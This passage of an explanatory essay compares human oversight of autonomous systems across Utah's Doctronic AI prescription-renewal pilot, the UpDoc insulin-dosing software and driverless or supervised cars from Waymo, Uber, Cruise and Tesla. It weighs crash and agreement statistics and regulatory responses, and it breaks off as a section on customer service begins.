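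The system would be selective automation if it renewed prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The worst mistake it could make on its own is to renew a medicine that the patient should have stopped or changed. It shouldn't be able to refuse anyone on its own, because a doctor decides the cases it escalates. However, the contract's reporting rules also mention requests that the AI has "denied".

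The first three checks establish that the prescription is genuine and current. The system relies on the patient's answers to judge whether it is still right for her, and she can only report what she knows. Lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing, and early kidney disease often causes no symptoms, so she could answer every question truthfully and still get a renewal she shouldn't have. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this point in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. Public documents don't show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes, and its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

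### What the state waived

Letting software authorise a prescription would ordinarily break Utah's licensing laws. In 2024, the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it the power to suspend particular rules temporarily, so that companies can test products the law would otherwise block. The Office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

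Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which promised not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals by AI, or against a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber. The contract also excuses the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available. In return, Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, which must include complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. The state can end the arrangement at any time.

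Patients kept their right to sue. Federal law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and a state can't waive that. But AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The makers of the autonomous eye-screening systems had to submit trial results to the FDA. Doctronic's main evidence of accuracy was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, and the company's two founders were among its authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the consultations. But the study provides little evidence of how well the system would renew prescriptions, because urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, and a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient.

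### What the system may renew

The contract limits Doctronic to 192 listed drugs. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The company also left all injected drugs, including insulin, off the list. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

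These limits rule out several serious errors, such as choosing the wrong drug for a new illness or supplying painkillers to someone addicted to them. The system's operating domain is also easy to check, because the permitted drugs are on a list.

The domain is still much wider than eye screening, which covers a single disease. Doctronic's list runs from vitamin E to drugs for asthma, depression, dementia and irregular heartbeat. Each has its own side effects, interactions and reasons to stop taking it, so a good record with one is only weak evidence that the system will handle another well.

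### Taking the doctor away in three phases

The contract removes the doctor from the approvals gradually. Doctors continue to handle escalated cases in every phase.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Design for approved renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Copilot |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Autopilot |
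| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Autopilot |

Later accounts don't agree with this or with each other. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Nonalgorithmic also applies the 250 to each class, but keeps the 1,000 later reviews from the earlier account. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company samples 10% of cases as early as phase two.

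The contract allows the Office's director to amend the protocol in writing, so the terms may have changed after the signing. The pilot's slow progress is consistent with counting renewals separately for each drug class. The list has nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 reviews before the last class left phase one. For phase two, the accounts differ on whether a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards or only one in ten.

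The contract sets no pass mark for any phase. It lists what to measure in phase one: how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. But the contract doesn't settle whether Doctronic could move on with an agreement rate of 85%, or even 99%. The state told its medical licensing board that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, but didn't define the term. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, since a careless system would have one too.

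Even if phase one found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the 3/n rule, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Most would presumably be taking a few common medicines, and some of the other drugs would reach phase two untested. Counting 250 cases for each drug class would be much safer, although the 1.2% limit would then apply to each class separately.

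Sampling in phase three would help catch common faults but not rare ones. Suppose Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is seriously wrong. A 5–10% sample would include such a case about once every 10 to 20 months, and the doctor would still have to recognise the error.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, without the number of cases, and warns that the sample was small. The table converts these percentages to outcomes per 1,000 requests the AI assessed, assuming that the doctors' verdicts on escalations apply to all escalations.

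| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **AI escalated the request** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The company prefers to cite 97%, the share that at least one of two doctors accepted. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so this could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals and doubted 9% of them, as the first doctors did, another 59 would have been in dispute. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often an ordinary doctor would have approved a renewal the AI recommended.

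The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which needed good results to reach the next phase. That is a good reason for someone else to check a sample, though it doesn't mean the doctors were lenient. The state has since started an independent review.

Independent reviewers would have another problem if they used the same files. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with the AI is only weak evidence that a renewal was safe. If a patient didn't know that her kidneys were failing, neither the AI nor the doctor would know, and both would approve a renewal that might hurt her.

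The results also can't show what would have happened without the doctors, because a doctor authorised every renewal. The pilot produced no reports of serious harm in its first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

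It also depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse is unlikely to blame a renewal from the spring. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow Doctronic's patients and compare their hospital admissions and blood tests with those of similar people who got ordinary renewals. The state hasn't announced such a comparison, and according to the status page, most measures of benefit are scheduled for later phases too.

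Overcautious escalations can also harm patients. A false alarm in eye screening leads to an unnecessary appointment, but here it can delay a medicine, and someone who runs out of a blood thinner has a higher risk of a stroke. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Some tuning may well be right, since doctors would have approved nearly a third of the escalated cases. But tuning changes the threshold for escalation, so agreement rates measured beforehand don't apply to the tuned system. The contract doesn't require phase one to start again after such a change.

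### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the launch. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision in which someone must reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

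The state refused the next day. Its main reason, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. The response adds that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the Office could cancel the pilot if it missed its "safety benchmarks", and that the board's role is advisory.

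This was a fair answer about phase one, but the board objected mainly to what happens after it. A doctor's approval can't justify a system designed to work without one. It would also be hard to cancel the pilot for missing a benchmark while the benchmarks have no set values.

Two weeks later, in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made the stronger argument that ordinary renewals often get little review. In many clinics, a doctor who may never have met the patient works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they can't see. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber, which in Utah can be a 30-day supply.

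Doctronic's renewals should be compared with doctors' current practice, but nobody has measured how carefully doctors review renewals. The memorandum concedes that national data on this are limited. Utah could have collected some by mixing a few hundred ordinary renewals in with Doctronic's and not telling its reviewers which were which.

The memorandum also acknowledges that the comparisons are loose. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. An emergency refill covers a gap until the patient reaches her prescriber, whereas a Doctronic renewal replaces that contact. A patient's recent history also matters most in long-term illness. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their health or circumstances have changed.

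Leaving things as they are also does harm. The memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If Doctronic reached people who would otherwise go without their medicines, it could do more good than harm even with a fairly high error rate, just as a moderately accurate eye test can be better than no test.

The number of its users in that position is unknown. According to one estimate in the memorandum, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But everyone who uses the service has a labelled bottle, and therefore had a prescriber fairly recently. Some would otherwise have gone without their medicine, while others would have waited a few days for their own doctor to renew it.

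### Whether the list was low-impact

Doctronic's application described routine renewals as lower-risk patient encounters. The same May memorandum is the best test of that claim because the state used it to defend the list and then propose changes.

The defence was that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the Office proposed the following safeguards.

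| Drug | Use | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Questions about bleeding before every renewal, current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit at about day 90, then a doctor's review twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Inflammation | No AI renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every three months |
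| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at day 90 |

Four of these drugs now needed laboratory results, so the state's description of its own list was wrong. Flecainide can itself cause fatal heart rhythms in some people with heart disease, so its safety depends on the current condition of the patient's heart. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the proposed questions cover warning signs such as unusual bruising and black stools, as well as recent aspirin use and planned surgery. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a doctor.

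The revised rules also have gaps. Ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set using blood tests, are on the list but have no new checks. The list also includes ketorolac, a strong painkiller, without specifying the form. US labelling limits the tablets to five days' use, but Doctronic's shortest renewal is 30 days. The system's guidelines may well catch such a request, but ketorolac's inclusion shows that the list isn't limited to what the memorandum calls "maintenance medications".

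Most of the 192 drugs are probably low-risk for most people, but a few may account for most of the danger. Removing flecainide would make the pilot program only slightly less convenient and would prevent one of the worst possible errors.

The history of the drug list also supports the licensing board's complaint. Several doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before the launch and had some drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on. Within months, members of the boards the state hadn't consulted objected to flecainide.

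The memorandum also considered the larger gap, that the AI can't see the patient's medical record. One option was to require access to the record, or else a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, before the AI could renew anything. The Office preferred to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined. It thought a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most and a doctor reviewed every renewal. The proposed safeguards contradict the first reason, and the second stops being true when phase one ends.

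Some changes followed. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah lists the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide, a clearer process for certain others, better requirements on medical records, and changes to Doctronic's terms of service. The old terms said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office had objected to both provisions because they undermine a patient's right to sue. But Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that the terms still capped damages, required private arbitration and denied any doctor–patient relationship. Unlike the maker of IDx-DR, Doctronic hadn't offered to take responsibility for its system's errors, though it does carry malpractice insurance.

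### UpDoc and insulin

Insulin is more dangerous than nearly anything on Doctronic's list, because too much can make a patient unconscious within hours. Yet the FDA has cleared a system, UpDoc, that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that summarised the clearance, the FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route on the basis that an earlier product for adults with type 2 diabetes had the same intended use.

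A clinician first writes a plan for each patient that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, or connects a glucose meter, and the software calculates the next instruction. DHInsights describes this as adjusting the dose within limits that clinicians have set. If no one reviews each instruction, UpDoc is an autopilot for individual dose changes, although a clinician has approved the limits for that patient.

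Unlike UpDoc, Doctronic never changes a dose, but its limits are the same for everyone, and the AI can renew a prescription without a clinician at the company having considered the patient. Mistakes should also show sooner with UpDoc, because the next glucose readings should reveal a wrong insulin dose and the software or the clinician can then respond, whereas a wrong renewal of lisinopril produces no reading. UpDoc's design suggests that an AI can safely manage a more dangerous drug if a clinician sets limits for each patient and errors show up quickly, although its clearance doesn't prove that its patients do better. Doctronic could copy part of this by asking the original prescriber to state how long the AI may renew a drug and which test results would end that permission.

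### The pilot at the end of 2026

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare also reported that it was in phase one. Neither the state nor the company appears to have announced phase two since then.

The contract was due to end on 24 October and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic, a newsletter by Azra Bihorac, described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

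The latest figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most 26%. This is far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months, but the two percentages probably measure different things, since many people may have dropped out, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Still, the low completion rate means that the published results describe a minority of the people who tried the service.

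At a rate of fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, doctors would check only about three to seven cases a month in phase three. They would need at least three years to review 250 cases, the number required in phase one.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If reviewers had checked all of the nearly 600 renewals, the rate would be about 2.2%, close to the 3% of recommendations that neither doctor had accepted earlier in the year. The system has therefore not had the error-free run that would have put its error rate below 1.2%. The company reports no adverse events, and a disagreement does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed.

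Ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, are conducting the independent review, and their results don't appear to be public yet. Meanwhile, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies with pilots in October: Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators. Having evaluators from the start is an improvement on the Doctronic pilot, in which the company's own doctors produced the first results.

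On 24 November, the Office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating each output for the specific patient before it reaches her, with the power to change or reject it. Checking outputs afterwards or checking only a sample doesn't count, so phases two and three wouldn't meet the definition. Under the draft, Doctronic could run them only with a temporary agreement like the one it already has.

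Phase one may not pass either. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too little time or information to judge the case, and Doctronic's doctors judged renewals based on the information the chatbot had collected.

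## Driverless taxis and supervised driver assistance

A car that misjudges a crossing can kill someone within seconds, whereas people usually have days or weeks to notice that an AI has wrongly renewed a prescription. Driving therefore fails the low-impact test, and the case for removing the driver has to rest on reliability and scope.

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation by level. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains how the main levels differ. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 4 system does all the driving under stated conditions and needs nobody at the wheel. Level 3, in which the driver may stop watching but must take over when asked, is very rare.

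In the terms used here, Level 2 is an autopilot with a person on the loop, though it sounds like a copilot. The car turns the wheel without the driver approving it first, and the driver then has a moment to overrule it.

### Why Google dropped its highway system

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By 2012 its software could drive on highways, and the company considered a product that would do so while the driver watched. It lent cars to employees for their commutes. The employees promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were filming them.

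In an October 2015 progress report, Google described how quickly its employees came to trust the car. One turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped, put on make-up or used their phones. He said they struggled to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Bainbridge had predicted much the same for plant operators. Google abandoned the product and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

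Both accounts come from a company that now sells driverless rides, and they describe a small group of volunteers, though these volunteers had more reason to behave than most customers would. At 65 miles per hour, the car would have travelled about 29 metres every second while the man searched for his laptop.

### The Tempe crash

Uber relied on paid supervisors when it tested its self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, with an operator behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

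The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

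It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its software relied on that operator, who had nothing to do for most of each trip, to brake in an emergency.

Removing the operator wouldn't have saved Herzberg, because the software was nowhere near good enough to drive alone. But Uber was testing that software on public roads because it counted on a person to make up for its faults.

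### What regulators found about Autopilot

Tesla sold a Level 2 system, Autopilot, to the public. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, closed an investigation that reviewed 956 crashes. Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In more than half of the crashes that the agency could examine closely enough to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

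NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. The agency opened a new inquiry into whether those warnings were enough, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

These are counts of crashes, not rates, so they can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. They do show that drivers often failed to act when they had time to.

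### Where and how a Waymo drives

A Waymo taxi has no driver to take over, so its operating domain has to exclude whatever it can't handle. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says on its safety data page that none of its current cities gets much snow. A good record in Phoenix therefore doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis blizzard.

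A Level 4 car must also be able to bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. If it encounters something confusing, it can escalate to a remote worker, who gives it information about the scene but doesn't take over the driving.

Stopping safely can be difficult for a driverless car. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is safe after most collisions, but she was underneath it. Cruise failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA and took its driverless cars off the road that month.

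### The crash record

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS. It compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, and human drivers covered 222 billion miles. The comparison excludes freeways, where driverless Waymos weren't yet operating.

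The researchers first had to make the crash reports comparable. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. The table shows the per-mile rate of these crashes divided by the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

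| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

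Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The mix of cities hardly affects this figure. At each city's human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and the actual 64 is 67% fewer. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that is based on only two crashes.

Other cars rear-ended Waymos less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

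Waymo's own figures cover more recent driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company calculates them with the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by its researchers. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published totals imply about 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024 for human drivers, and three serious ones against an expected 58. The 95% intervals, which account only for chance, are roughly 79% to 85% for the first reduction and 85% to 99% for the second.

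The larger dataset also settles the doubt about cyclists. Waymo had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, where the benchmark predicted 65.

### What the record can show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short for the result to mean much. Human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average only 1.1 over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

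In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20% with the same confidence would require about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

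Waymo has almost reached the first figure, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Any fatal crashes are counted among its three serious crashes. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

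Waymo is far from the second figure, 8.8 billion miles. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in six months. At that pace it would need more than 40 years, though a larger fleet would get there sooner. The total already combines many software versions, and Waymo will have changed its software many more times by then.

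Serious injuries are therefore the best available guide to deaths, and a reasonable one, because a car that rarely has violent crashes should rarely kill. But a rare fault that caused only fatal crashes could go unnoticed for a long time. Demanding proof first also does harm if it delays safer cars. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled different release dates and found that introducing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

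### How much depends on the benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figures cover 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's own record runs to June 2026.

| City | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo cars, Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
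| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by about 47%. This adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference between Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco the benchmark is more than five times the IIHS rate. Waymo uses county data there and gives extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS uses an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

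Weighting by street is fairer in principle, because it avoids comparing a taxi in a crowded city centre with a commuter in a quiet suburb. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had. Without that city, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 73%. The advantage is smaller against the IIHS rates, but Waymo's count would still be 47% to 63% lower in each of the four cities. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its count includes minor injuries that most people would never report to the police.

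The average driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A city deciding whether robotaxis should replace sober professional taxi drivers would need those drivers' crash rates, but Waymo says no public data allow a full comparison. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly fills this gap, finding that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

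Empty cars are a further complication, because nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved a car with nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all driverless operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures someone. The effect on Waymo's overall record is smaller. If its empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, the IIHS total of injury crashes, including those where the injury was uncertain, would have risen from 21 to about 29, still far below the 84 expected from human drivers.

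### Relying on the company's reports

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, but Waymo does it voluntarily. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors.

Companies' descriptions of crashes can also bias the results. Jang had a language model read the reports and decide which vehicle had struck the other. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the model agreed on only seven. IIHS researchers also used these descriptions to determine who struck whom, so they may have undercounted the crashes in which a Waymo hit someone else. Using the recorded point of contact, Jang still found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were struck,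 while human drivers did both equally often.

Teoh and colleagues made a larger judgement about which crashes a person would have reported, and excluded 308 of Waymo's on that basis. Police had some involvement in 16% of the excluded crashes across all companies. Adding back the same share for Waymo would bring its total to about 113, still 41% below the 192 expected of human drivers. Waymo's record would be no better than that of human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly excluded at least 128 of the 308 crashes, or more than 40%.

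### School buses and faults shared by a fleet

A crash rate doesn't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymos that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before its lights went off or its stop arm folded in.

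The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and in an email of 24 November 2025 an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars can simply mean a software update, and Waymo said every affected car already had it.

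The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Both claims can be true, since the violations could all date from the winter and police don't see every violation. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin cases.

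Cars that share software also share its faults. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all the recalled cars had the fault. By late November the recall covered 4,488 cars, after 11 such incidents, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

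Waymo responded by keeping its cars off freeways until it had a final fix. Because the company can enforce its cars' operating domain, it can remove a type of road from thousands of them at once, which no regulator could do with human drivers. It could also have restricted its cars around school buses by accepting the Austin district's request. Such faults don't show up in a fleet's crash rate until someone gets hurt, so cities also need reports of near misses and traffic violations.

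### Tesla's supervised and driverless services

Tesla now offers both designs. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system is Level 2, so the owner must watch the road even when the car drives the whole trip. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's driver assistance between January and September 2026. Of these, 414 happened away from highways, almost three times as many as in the same months of 2025. Tesla claims the system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

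Neither figure is conclusive. Motorhead is an openly critical blog, and a rise in crashes doesn't by itself mean a rise in risk, because people are using the system more. The blog argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, but also notes that city driving, which is harder, has risen from 36% to 42% of the total. Tesla's figure covers the system and an attentive owner together, so it can't show how safe the car would be alone.

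Tesla's driverless taxis have a much shorter record than Waymo's. In October, NHTSA put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Tesla has also put its Cybercab into service, a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal (NOTUS, 2026, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*). Federal investigators almost immediately began reviewing how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

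*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight Cybercab crashes in about two months. Without the mileage and the severity of each crash, that could be a good record or a terrible one. Human drivers in the IIHS study had eight police-reported crashes about every two million miles, but companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash they are supposed to, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Waymo's record doesn't show how safe the Cybercab is either, because Tesla's cars use different sensors and software.

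### When a supervisor makes a car less safe

No one seems to have run an experiment comparing the same car on the same roads with and without a supervisor. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's isn't a substitute, because the cars differ so much. The evidence that supervision is a weak safeguard comes from Google's commuters, the Tempe operator and the Autopilot crashes, where people who had agreed to watch the road didn't.

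These cases also suggest that a driver's supervision is weakest when the car rarely needs help. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few miles has a reason to stay alert. If the car improves until it needs help once in 10,000 miles, most drivers will go a year or so without having to step in, and then have a few seconds to recognise the danger and act. In the cost formula, the AI's error rate has fallen, but so has the share of its errors that the driver catches. Crashes can increase if the drop in the share caught outweighs the drop in errors.

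A car that still needs help every few hundred miles would be far more dangerous with nobody in the driver's seat, so a driver's boredom doesn't justify releasing a system that isn't good enough to drive alone. A developer that needs supervisors for testing can train them, limit their hours, monitor their eyes and put two in each car, but a company selling to the public can do much less.

Waymo still uses people, but in a different role. When a car needs to know whether a street is closed, it sends a query to a remote worker and can wait for the answer. The worker doesn't have to notice the problem, and the car must never depend on a quick reply to avoid a crash.

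## Customer service, where single errors are cheap

When an AI gives a shopper the wrong delivery date, the result is usually an irritated email and perhaps a voucher, whereas a driverless car's mistake can kill. Customer service is therefore a good place to test whether low impact can make up for an error rate that would be unacceptable on a road or in a clinic. Companies have also tried both approaches, with some having an employee read the AI's suggested reply before sending it and others letting the AI reply directly.

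### Helping the person who answers

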